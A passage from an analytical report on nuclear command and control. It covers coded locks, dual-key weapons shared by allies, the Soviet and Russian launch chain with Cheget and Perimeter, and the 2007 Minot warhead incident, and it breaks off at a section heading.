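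The Air Force's sentence might be true in a narrow sense. The 1973 manual refers to a "secure code" that the panel passed on when an officer turned the switch. Perhaps the equipment stored that code, and the zeros were only the dial settings. The sentence would also be true if it meant only that nobody had ever unlocked a Minuteman for a wartime launch. In both cases the crew could unlock the missiles without hearing from anyone, so neither reading would change how much control Washington had.

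Even with the code set to zeros, launching took two officers in a center and normally a vote from a second center. But they were all missile crew members under the same command, and they needed nothing from an outsider. Colleagues also worried about some of the crews' superiors. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command until 1964, and who feared that Power "was not stable" and could launch the force himself.

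It is less clear why the command left the dials at zeros. A common explanation is that it feared the codes would not reach crews in an emergency. That fits Lemnitzer's objection, but the manuals give no reason for the setting. Bellovin wrote in 2025 that real codes were introduced because Blair alerted Congress. In its own history, the command instead connected them to its plan to let one officer in each crew sleep. The history is better evidence because the command wrote it at the time.

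### Why the Navy went without

The Navy resisted PALs longest. Holifield and Lemnitzer had agreed in 1962 that weapons on American ships were already fully under American control, so the original reason for PALs did not apply. Kennedy's order extended to aircraft on carriers in European waters, but Wiesner's list did not include missile submarines.

The case against depending on a code from outside was also strongest for submarines. A boat hides by staying deep, where few radio signals reach it. Bellovin puts the rate of the very slow signals that do at about one bit per minute. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so receiving it would take about 20 minutes, plus the time for the rest of the order. A boat can receive faster signals nearer the surface, but the transmitters ashore might not survive an attack. The Navy instead relied on requiring several officers to take part.

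That changed after the Cold War. According to Bellovin, the Navy had a control system on its submarine missiles by 1997, following the Kirkpatrick committee's advice to keep the combinations to the submarines' safes ashore. The safe holds a key the crew needs to fire, and the combination arrives with the launch order. The lock is therefore on the launch equipment, not inside the warhead.

In Feaver's terms, the Navy gave up some positive control for more negative control, at a time when a surprise attack on American command posts seemed much less likely than in 1962.

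### Britain and Pakistan

Britain, by contrast, does not put coded locks on its submarines' nuclear missiles. The letters of last resort would be pointless if a captain also needed a code from London. The Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, had no coded locks either. The BBC reported in 2007 that arming one required a cylindrical key like those for bicycle locks. It also reported that the Navy had resisted coded locks partly because they implied that senior officers might disobey orders. Britain therefore depends on the crew's discipline and on the difficulty of boarding a submerged submarine.

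Pakistan says its weapons have coded locks of its own design. American officials considered sharing PAL technology after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials were also wary, because an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent about $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. China had asked for lock technology in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because explaining the locks would have revealed too much about American weapons.

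Outsiders cannot check Pakistan's claim. Even if every weapon has a lock, its protection depends on who holds the codes and when they release them. A lock would matter most once short-range missiles were sent to the front with their warheads attached, but officers there might already have the code by then.

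## Dual-key weapons shared by two governments

A coded lock gives control to whoever has the code, which for American weapons in Europe is the United States. The country where the weapons are based may also want the power to stop their use, and a dual-key arrangement provides it.

Dual-key control guards against a rogue officer, as a two-person rule does, but also against an ally's decision. The two officers in a Minuteman launch center answer to the same president, so if he gives a mistaken order, both receive it. In a dual-key launch, each officer waits for an order from a different government, so one may refuse because his government disagrees with the other's decision.

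### The Thor missiles in Britain

From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles in eastern England. Each could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs the arrangement from government records and letters from former launch officers. An agreement of February 22, 1958, required the British and American governments to decide jointly whether to launch the missiles, "in the light of the circumstances at the time" and of their duty to defend other NATO members. It did not specify how a president and a prime minister would reach a joint decision within minutes.

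The squadrons received an American order from Strategic Air Command through its 7th Air Division and, at the same time, a British order from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. British crews ran the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. The British key started the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead.

One former launch officer described five phases:

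1. The crew checked the equipment and the targeting data and began the countdown.
2. The shelter rolled back, the missile rose to vertical, and the crew entered the target.
3. The crew loaded the fuel and checked the target data and valves again.
4. The missile switched to its own power, and the crew topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. The crew received authenticated launch codes, the officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

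The launch sequence took about 15 minutes. Crews could pause it eight minutes from launch, with the missile upright but unfueled, or two minutes from launch, with the missile fueled. A fueled missile could wait only two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of its parts, and it then needed six hours to recover. Because the officers turned their keys only in the last phase, crews could prepare the missiles while the two governments were still deciding.

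### Whether either side could act alone

Taken literally, this division of the keys meant that Britain could prevent a launch by withholding its key. The United States could keep the warhead from exploding by withholding its own, though the missile could presumably still fly.

The British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, and Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that he could have overridden the British. The American veto depended on this man and his key, which he normally kept in a safe. The Thors never had coded locks, and Twigge and Scott do not rule out that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis, though they found no sign that any crew considered it. A former launch officer recalled that devising ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intentions. In 1960, a British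 officer armed a Thor by accident, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in all the missiles.

Neither key controlled preparations for a launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thors at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The 7th Air Division would have known, but Scott Sagan, whom Twigge and Scott cite, found no indication in the available records that senior officials in Washington knew Britain had raised its nuclear alert. Those officials were meanwhile treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of Soviet intentions.

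### Custody of a warhead on another country's missile

American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads. The first plan for the Thor missiles met this requirement easily, because Americans would store the warheads separately until a crisis. Preparing a missile would take 57 hours if its warhead was stored at Lakenheath, an American air base, or 24 hours if it was stored at a main Thor base. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960, the governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes.

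A letter that month to the secretary of state, Christian Herter, objected that American custody now amounted to holding one of the two firing keys. Britain held the other, so it could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds. The objection seems sound, because a guard can keep other people away from a stored warhead, but the American at a Thor site was surrounded by the people he was supposed to keep from using it.

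The United States also placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. In Italy, Italian crews operated the missiles and Americans controlled the arming of the warheads, much as in Britain. The main difference was that NATO's supreme commander, an American general, controlled the Jupiters as part of the alliance's forces, while Britain had its own chain of command down to the Thor squadrons. The supreme commander needed the agreement of the American and host governments to launch the Jupiters. Even close allies found these arrangements confusing. On October 28, 1962, the British prime minister's private secretary asked the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey.

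According to the National Security Archive, the United States formally had custody and control of its nuclear weapons in Turkey, but who actually controlled them was sometimes unclear until the Kennedy administration tightened the arrangements. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy feared that someone would fire the Jupiter missiles without authorization. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instructed the American custodians to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried, which suggests that Kennedy did not consider the American key a sufficient safeguard. The Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters in April 1963 under the secret deal with the Soviet Union that had helped end the crisis.

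### Why a code replaced the American key

A foreign crew could take a key from the American who held it, but not a code kept at a distant headquarters. Allied aircraft standing ready with complete weapons alarmed congressional inspectors in 1960. Coded locks allow this practice while preventing the pilots from arming the weapons without the code.

The code replaced only the key held by the United States, which owns the weapons. The host government can refuse without a lock because it supplies the aircraft and the pilot. Both governments must still get a message to the base. If the American code and the host's order each have an independent 90 percent chance of arriving in wartime, the chance that both arrive is 81 percent.

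### NATO's shared bombs

NATO still shares nuclear weapons in this way. The United States keeps B61 bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and American troops guard them. In a war, allied pilots could carry some of them on their own countries' aircraft. Critics object that control would then pass to countries that have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to receive nuclear weapons. When the treaty was drafted in the 1960s, the United States held that no transfer would take place until a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer apply.

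NATO says publicly that a nuclear mission can go ahead only if its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, explicitly approves it and the American president and the British prime minister authorize it. It is unclear whether the prime minister's authorization applies to American bombs or only to British weapons.

Only some of these consents are physically enforced. Nobody can arm the bomb without the American code, and an allied aircraft needs its own government's order to take off. The planning group's approval, by contrast, is a political commitment and could be hard to obtain. If each of the group's 31 governments independently agreed 98 percent of the time, all 31 would agree only 53 percent of the time. Allies influence one another, so the real figure would differ, but a president in a hurry would have a strong reason to settle for less than unanimity.

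### Britain's F-35As

Britain announced in 2025 that it would rejoin NATO's nuclear mission with its own aircraft. It plans to buy 12 F-35A fighter-bombers and base them at RAF Marham, according to McDowall and Kristensen's *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026). The purchase has looked uncertain at times. In June 2026, European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026) relayed press reports that Britain might drop it, and Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* described officials as still evaluating the fleet's size and refueling needs that July. By August, El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026) again reported a purchase of at least 12.

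The bombs would be American, so Britain would be in roughly the same position as it was with the Thors, with a code in place of the American key. It could refuse to use the bombs but could not use them alone. This matters less to Britain than to other hosts because Britain has its own submarine missiles. Some British strategists want more independence than the F-35A would give. Bowen argues in *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* (2026) for a second nuclear system under sovereign British control.

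Britain has less control over American aircraft on its soil than it had over the Thor missiles. McDowall and Kristensen describe satellite images of new security fencing around 22 nuclear-capable aircraft shelters at Lakenheath, but it is not publicly known whether American bombs are already there. If they are, the American wing at the base could carry them without any British pilot's consent. An understanding from the early 1950s makes the use of American bombers based in Britain a joint decision. The Thor negotiators made their agreement consistent with that understanding, but also gave Britain a key, which it does not have for the bombers.

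### France keeps the only key

France offers its partners a role in its nuclear strategy but no veto. At the Île Longue submarine base on March 2, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron introduced what he called "forward deterrence" and announced an increase in the number of French warheads, according to China Military Online's *How will France's nuclear expansion reshape Europe's security landscape?* (2026). By October, ten European countries had joined the initiative. EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* reported that French Rafale jets had just flown a simulated nuclear mission with British Typhoons, and that France kept sole authority over any use of its weapons.

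The plan also includes new infrastructure and links for communications, early warning and intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (Höller, 2026) reports that a nuclear-capable Rafale has already stayed temporarily at the German air base of Nörvenich. Germany can decline to host such an aircraft, but it has no say over how the aircraft is used once it is back in France.

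Marcuz (2026), in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, presents the French policy as a complement to American protection, not a replacement. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) goes further, arguing that the policy's success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. If that is right, allies still need the American bombs they help to control, even with a French promise over which they have no say.

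### What Russia and Belarus claim

Belarus claims a veto over the use of the nuclear weapons on its territory, and has also claimed sole authority to use them. In December 2024, Aliaksandr Valfovich, the head of its Security Council, said that each country's president had his own "red button" and that only the Belarusian president could use the nuclear weapons in Belarus. The research group iSANS's study of such statements, *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2*, interprets this as an imitation of NATO's dual key. President Alexander Lukashenko has repeatedly described any decision to use the weapons as a joint one.

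The treaty the two countries signed that month is vaguer. Under it, a decision to use Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus to protect Belarus follows a "procedure approved by the sides", according to Interfax's *State Duma ratifies Russia-Belarus Security Guarantees Treaty*. The treaty does not define the procedure. Russia's nuclear doctrine, updated a few weeks earlier, leaves the decision to the Russian president alone. OSW's *Security above all* (2024), an analysis from a Polish government-funded institute, concludes that only the Kremlin has the authority to use the weapons.

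Eurasia Daily Monitor's *New Security Arrangements Between Moscow and Minsk Cement Russia's Influence (Part 2)* agrees that Belarus has only an advisory role, but suggests that Lukashenko's "button" may be a set of codes for the warheads' locks. If Belarusian officers had to enter the codes, they could refuse. That would be a true second key only if Russian officers could not enter the codes themselves, and there is no public evidence of such a restriction.

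The Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, is a better test of Belarus's claims. Putin said in December 2024 that Belarus would choose the targets for Oreshniks on its territory. A year later, as the first unit went on duty there, the Belarusian defense minister repeated the claim, and the Russian state news agency TASS withdrew his statement as erroneous. Taranov (2026), in *Belarus Liable for Oreshnik but Lacks Control*, takes the withdrawal as indirect confirmation that only Moscow commands the unit. Lithuania's security service, the VSD, also expects Russia to keep full control, because the missiles belong to Russia's strategic forces.

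It is uncertain whether there are any nuclear warheads in Belarus. Lukashenko says there are, but iSANS had found no evidence of them as of December 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes mock warhead deliveries on the Belarusian side during a May 2026 exercise. These deliveries showed that the two armies practice for a nuclear role, but not that real warheads were present. In November 2026, Lukashenko said he was open to removing the nuclear-capable missiles if the West did not move weapons closer to Russia's borders, according to Kommersant's *Лукашенко допустил вывоз из Белоруссии ракет, способных нести ядерное оружие* (2026). He spoke as if Belarus co-owned the missiles, but his offer would mean little without Russia's agreement.

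Russia may benefit from letting Belarus exaggerate its role. Eurasia Daily Monitor points out that if people believe Belarus shares the decision, it also shares the blame, and that Western retaliation might fall on Belarus first.

### Restraint or reassurance

Britain had its own orders, its own crews and a key that was needed to launch the Thor missiles. This supports the view that dual keys are a restraint, but Britain's key placed only a narrow restraint on the United States, which owned the warheads. In 1962, the United States had an estimated 5,000 other warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, so a British refusal would have kept 60 missiles out of a nuclear war but would not have prevented the war. The owner's veto over an ally may matter more, because Italy and Turkey had no nuclear weapons of their own to use instead.

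Good evidence also supports the view that shared keys mainly reassure allies. While the British government was negotiating over the missiles, the Labour opposition was attacking it for having too little control over American nuclear operations in Britain. The government asked for a clause covering any later missiles on American bases that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control". Denis Healey, who became defence secretary in 1964, later judged that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Taking part in the nuclear mission gives allies a reason for confidence beyond a promise.

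A shared key can provide both a veto and reassurance, but the need for reassurance makes the veto harder to use. On October 26, 1962, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to Kennedy that Britain immobilize its Thor missiles under United Nations supervision to help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face over Cuba. Macmillan could have prevented their launch by withholding the British key. But he wanted Kennedy's approval for a public offer, and he held back when the White House replied that the idea was "not yet right". The top official at the Foreign Office had warned him that if he asked for more time before an American attack on Cuba, Kennedy would conclude that Britain wanted to "chicken out", causing lasting damage to relations. Britain had accepted the Thors partly to repair those relations after the Suez crisis of 1956.

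## Soviet and Russian release: the Cheget briefcase and blocking codes

The Soviet Union divided control of its nuclear weapons within one government, whereas a dual key divides control between two governments. Soviet political leaders gave permission to launch, and the General Staff, the military's highest command, held the codes that made a launch possible. Russia inherited this arrangement. Most public knowledge of it comes from memoirs, interviews and a few documents, and these accounts conflict on some of the most important points.

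### From separate warheads to blocking codes

The first Soviet bombs were so complicated that specialized crews had to assemble them from components. For about a decade, the weapons industry stored, assembled and delivered the bombs, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In 1958, a new branch of the defense ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over, but it kept the warheads in its own depots. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads, and Soviet bombers have apparently never patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard. The navy was an exception, because ships' crews took custody of their nuclear torpedoes, as on the submarine B-59.

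The weapons themselves had no locks. Orders to release them carried a code, which units checked against one that the General Staff had given them in advance.

In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union began keeping long-range missiles in silos, ready to fire, which made it impractical to store their warheads separately. The directorate's units installed each warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew. Designers later added blocking codes, which the General Staff kept. The launch equipment will not launch a missile without them.

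The designers also studied how many people should take part in a launch decision. They aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. This was probably more a goal than a calculated probability, since the odds of deliberate misuse are hard to calculate.

Around 1970, a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Central control suited this plan. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, so the General Staff could hold back the codes without losing the force, as long as its orders still got through.

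### From warning to launch

*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes Cheget as a portable terminal in a briefcase that is carried wherever the Russian president goes. Senior officials confer over a network code-named Kavkaz while they decide whether to launch. Kavkaz connects to Kazbek, a larger system that links everyone who commands the strategic nuclear forces.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, gives the most complete public account of the sequence:

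1. Satellites detect missile launches and radars confirm them. The early-warning center sends a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff, and terminals called Krokus show senior officers the scale of the attack and where the warheads would probably land.
2. The signal activates Kazbek. The president confers with the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, who reportedly have Chegets of their own.
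3. The president issues a preliminary command, which connects the links of the command system so that it can carry a launch order. In peacetime, the equipment is physically unable to execute one.
4. If the president decides to strike, the General Staff sends the launch order, or direct command. It contains a code that proves it is genuine, the chosen plan and the codes that unblock the launchers.
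5. Crews carry out the order, or the equipment launches the missiles by remote control.

The Cheget itself fires nothing. It passes the president's permission to the General Staff, which then has to send the order and the codes.

The same terms mean different things in different accounts. In his 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, Valery Yarynich, who helped develop the Soviet command system, described the preliminary command as an order that only raises the alert level, followed by a permission command and a direct command. Podvig uses "preliminary command" for the last two combined. After the 1991 coup, a witness named Pavlov told a US Senate subcommittee that political leaders generated the permission command and military leaders the direct command. Each step had a time limit, and if it expired, the blocking system switched itself back on, so a launch that stalled halfway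 would fail safe.

Experts also disagree about what would trigger the launch order. Podvig writes that the General Staff would normally wait until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond, for example if a single missile seemed to have been launched by accident. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, written about 1998, Blair instead describes the General Staff's main option as launch on warning, before the warheads land. He reports that the procedure gives the president ten minutes to decide.

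Podvig bases his argument on geography. The Soviet Union had no radars far forward to detect missiles early, and its satellites could help confirm an attack but did not add much warning time. Blair bases his on the weakness of the force in the 1990s, when Russia usually had only two missile submarines at sea and kept most of its mobile missiles in garages, where an attack could destroy them. Both may be right about different periods. Russia's published nuclear doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020, and the 2024 version extended this to warning of a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons against Russia. Podvig suspects that such statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, but they make it harder to assume that Russia would still wait.

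### Whether the president needs anyone's consent

Public accounts differ on who must authorize a nuclear launch. Yarynich wrote that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff "together prepare the authorization for the use of nuclear weapons", which suggests that all three must agree. In *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, Korda (2020) considers it more likely that the minister's and chief's briefcases relay the president's order, because neither the constitution nor military doctrine gives either official a say. Blair writes that the General Staff acts on permission from the president, the minister or the chief, which implies that any one of them is enough.

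Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the three independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly agreeing to a launch and a 90 percent chance of being reachable during an attack. If all three must agree, they wrongly authorize a launch once in a million attempts, but all of them are reachable only 73 percent of the time. If one is enough, someone is reachable 99.9 percent of the time, but the chance of wrongful authorization rises to about 3 percent.

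Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone, although he knows of no reliable information about who else had to be on the call. The 2001 chapter describes an obstacle to a first strike, which is that the system would not release a launch order without a "missile attack" signal. If no attack was under way, officers at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both the president and the defense minister. But the chapter acknowledges that there is almost no information about the Russian system, and it relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich, so agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems.

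Accounts differ on whether the General Staff could launch without the president. Blair argues that it could, because it has direct access to the unlock and launch codes. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the Soviet defense industry, said it could launch a retaliatory strike without presidential authorization. But Kramer (1991) writes in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* that the political leadership held some codes and the defense ministry held others, and that nobody could use a weapon without both.

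The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, published in 1992, compares the president's codes to legal ownership and the military's to possession. The comparison fits if Blair and Maslyukov are right. They probably are, because the General Staff needs usable codes to retaliate after the leaders are dead. The Pentagon war room is in a similar position.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, is a backup in case an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces. It uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the missile fields, they broadcast the launch order and its codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can launch on this signal even if their crews are dead.

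According to the 2001 chapter, a command post can order retaliation without hearing from the president only under three conditions. The president must have authorized it in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command. The equipment must confirm that contact with the president has been lost. Sensors must have detected nuclear explosions on the country's territory, for example from their seismic waves.

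Yarynich told an interviewer that the system would shut down if its link to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. If the link had failed, authority to launch would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who would decide whether to launch the rockets. Podvig cautions that no outsider knows how much discretion the officers would have.

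Soviet planners considered having Perimeter launch its rockets automatically but rejected the idea, partly because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process. In the original plan, once a leader had activated the system, the rockets would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Popular accounts often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself.

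*Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 Communist Party document in which Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Central Committee, complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He wanted leaders to switch it on in a crisis and notify the enemy. His complaint is good evidence that Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was not fully automated.

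Former officials also gave conflicting accounts. In 1992, General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that the country had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically. A year later, Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said that the armed forces' leadership had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice. Blair's phrase "quasi-automatic" is also easy to misread. Missiles can launch from their silos automatically, but by most accounts a person must first decide to send up the command rockets.

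Yarynich saw Perimeter as a protection against rash decisions. A president who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible after his death. In this respect it resembles Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders, but Perimeter also requires that nuclear weapons have already exploded. The officers in the bunker would have little chance to find out who had attacked or why.

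### The coup of August 1991

On August 18, 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros, in Crimea. Nine General Staff officers had come with him to operate his Cheget, and three of them were on duty in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his house. At 4:32 that afternoon they lost all their lines except a radio telephone to a local exchange, which stopped answering soon after five. The KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the president's communications and had cut them off. Its chairman was one of a group of officials trying to take power. General Valentin Varennikov, another plotter, told the senior duty officer that the lines were supposed to be down and would stay down for 24 hours.

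In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that looked after the president's terminal. He heard about the break after five, but nobody gave him a cause until 7:45 the next morning, when a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By then he had heard about the coup on the radio and drawn his own conclusions about the cause. The General Staff ordered the officers at Foros back to Moscow. They erased the terminal's memory and left with it that evening. Gorbachev did not regain control until he returned to Moscow on August 22.

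The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, still had Chegets. Yazov was one of the plotters. Tsypkin says Moiseyev supported them, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction after reporting the same thing. Tsypkin reports, based on Yarynich and on Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), that operators in Moscow deactivated both terminals. There is no evidence that anyone gave a Cheget to Gennady Yanaev, the vice president whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place. The heads of the missile forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he himself had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless.

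Kramer argued soon afterward that the disruption made a launch less likely, because the procedure needed so many people to act in the right order. Boldyrev's testimony seems to support this, since he told prosecutors that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that the briefcase was not essential and that senior generals had controlled the weapons all along. Blair likewise wrote that for three days Yazov and Moiseyev had the power to launch.

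These accounts are consistent if Boldyrev meant only the normal procedure, in which the president gives permission. Losing the terminal would then have prevented Gorbachev from giving permission, but the military would still have had the codes. During the coup, the people who held the codes were restrained mainly by one another, and several senior commanders doubted that the plotters would win.

The KGB's control of the telephone lines was easier to fix. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, broke up the KGB, and in 2003 Vladimir Putin put government communications under the service that guards the president and reports to him.

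### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar operators probably never received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site. The next day, Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget to confer with military leaders.

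In Blair's account, Russian officers thought a Western submarine might have fired the rocket and, for the first time, began a countdown to a launch decision. They took about eight minutes to conclude that it posed no threat, about two minutes before the deadline for deciding.

Podvig doubts most of this. The radar did detect the rocket and apparently raised an alarm that reached a command center in Moscow. But no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the Chegets that day. Podvig also cites a 2014 message from Blair himself as evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin had a reason to exaggerate because, as Tsypkin notes, control of the briefcase had become a symbol of political authority.

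The alarm was real, but the evidence that the president faced a countdown is weak. Podvig adds that even with the Chegets active, the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did. This is reassuring only if he is right that Russia would have waited for explosions before launching.

### Speed, central control and crews

| | United States | Russia |
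|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president alone | The president, perhaps with the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff |
| Who holds the unlock codes | The Pentagon war room and its alternates | The General Staff and reserve command posts |
| Time to the first launch | About 13 minutes after the president hears of an attack | Less than 15 minutes after detection, according to Blair |
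| Crews of land-based missiles | Normally needed to turn keys and vote | Can launch, but the General Staff can bypass them |
| If the leaders are dead | A successor decides; any advance authority is secret | Reserve command posts can launch through Perimeter, if the president has activated it |

The two systems are about equally fast when used for launch on warning. Blair reports that Russian submarines in port have shown they can fire within 9 to 15 minutes of receiving an order, close to the estimates for American submarines at sea. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union tested a link that would have let political leaders bypass the General Staff and launch some land-based missiles directly. The aim was to save a few minutes, but the link would also have removed the division between permission and codes.

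The larger difference is the role of the crews. In an American squadron, a few people in the right crews can hold up a launch by refusing to take part. Blair writes that the Russian General Staff can launch land-based missiles from war rooms near Moscow and elsewhere without the missile crews. Launching this way prevents a crew from blocking a valid order, but it also removes the last people who might refuse a bad one.

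In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Podvig, citing Yarynich, reports that only one obeyed, while the others recognized the order as a mistake. Their skepticism helped that day, but it could also have delayed the response to a genuine order.

Central control also depends on maintenance. Blair thought the Soviet system's safety features often exceeded American standards, but by the late 1990s he considered the system to be falling apart. He cited CIA reports of equipment that switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. In the fall of 1996, thieves stealing communications cables for their metal disrupted work at nuclear sites seven times. Russia has since spent heavily on early warning. A new national command center, with a section for strategic nuclear forces, opened in December 2014, according to the Nautilus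 Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Russian Life (2025) reported that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff still had separate terminals.

### Russia's 2026 statement on human control

In a report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia stated that its president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It also said that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", as translated by *Messages from Moscow*, which describes this as apparently Russia's first such statement. Other nuclear powers had already made similar pledges.

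Russia has been wary of more precise commitments. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it.

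The 2026 statement is compatible with Yarynich and Hoffman's description of Perimeter, in which officers in a bunker make the final decision. It doesn't specify which steps need a person, so it is also compatible with missiles launching from their silos without crews, as long as someone higher up gave the order.

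## When crews stop following the procedure: the US missile force, 2013 to 2014

A rule that people must take part in a nuclear decision protects only to the extent that they follow procedures. In 2013 and 2014, the Air Force found that many officers in its land-based missile force had stopped following them. Crews had left blast doors open when the rules required them shut, and dozens of officers had swapped answers to their monthly tests. An earlier warning came in 2007, when the Air Force's bomber force lost track of six nuclear warheads.

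### Six warheads on a bomber

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing, and nobody involved knew they were there. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale without their warheads, six to a rack called a pylon. Planners had swapped one of the two pylons due to fly that day for another. According to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, the change appeared in the movement plan but not in the documents crews used every day. A crew therefore fetched the original pylon, which still held its warheads. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) found that the squadron printed and signed a weekly schedule that nobody followed. Its staff worked from informal slides prepared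 by a very junior airman.

Four groups should have caught the mistake:

1. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every weapon inside before anyone did anything else.
2. The crew that towed the pylon should have checked its missiles.
3. The crew chief at the aircraft should have checked them before accepting the load.
4. The bomber's navigator should have checked all 12 missiles. He looked at one, on the pylon that really was unarmed.

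Minot's control center also failed to look up the pylon in its database (Baker 2007, *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*). The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until a ground crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

All four checks failed together because everyone believed these missiles were unarmed and crews had been taking shortcuts for years. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Staff had once marked unarmed pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by then they used a single sheet of paper. The bomber force had stopped requiring a signature and a serial-number check each time weapons changed hands. Some crews did not think the instruction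 to "verify" a payload meant looking at it. Each shortcut may have seemed harmless because other checks remained.

Inspectors had not noticed any of this. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the panel, told the Senate that inspections had become too narrow to show whether units were ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. The Air Force relieved three commanders and greatly increased its inspections of nuclear units.

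### A poor grade at Minot

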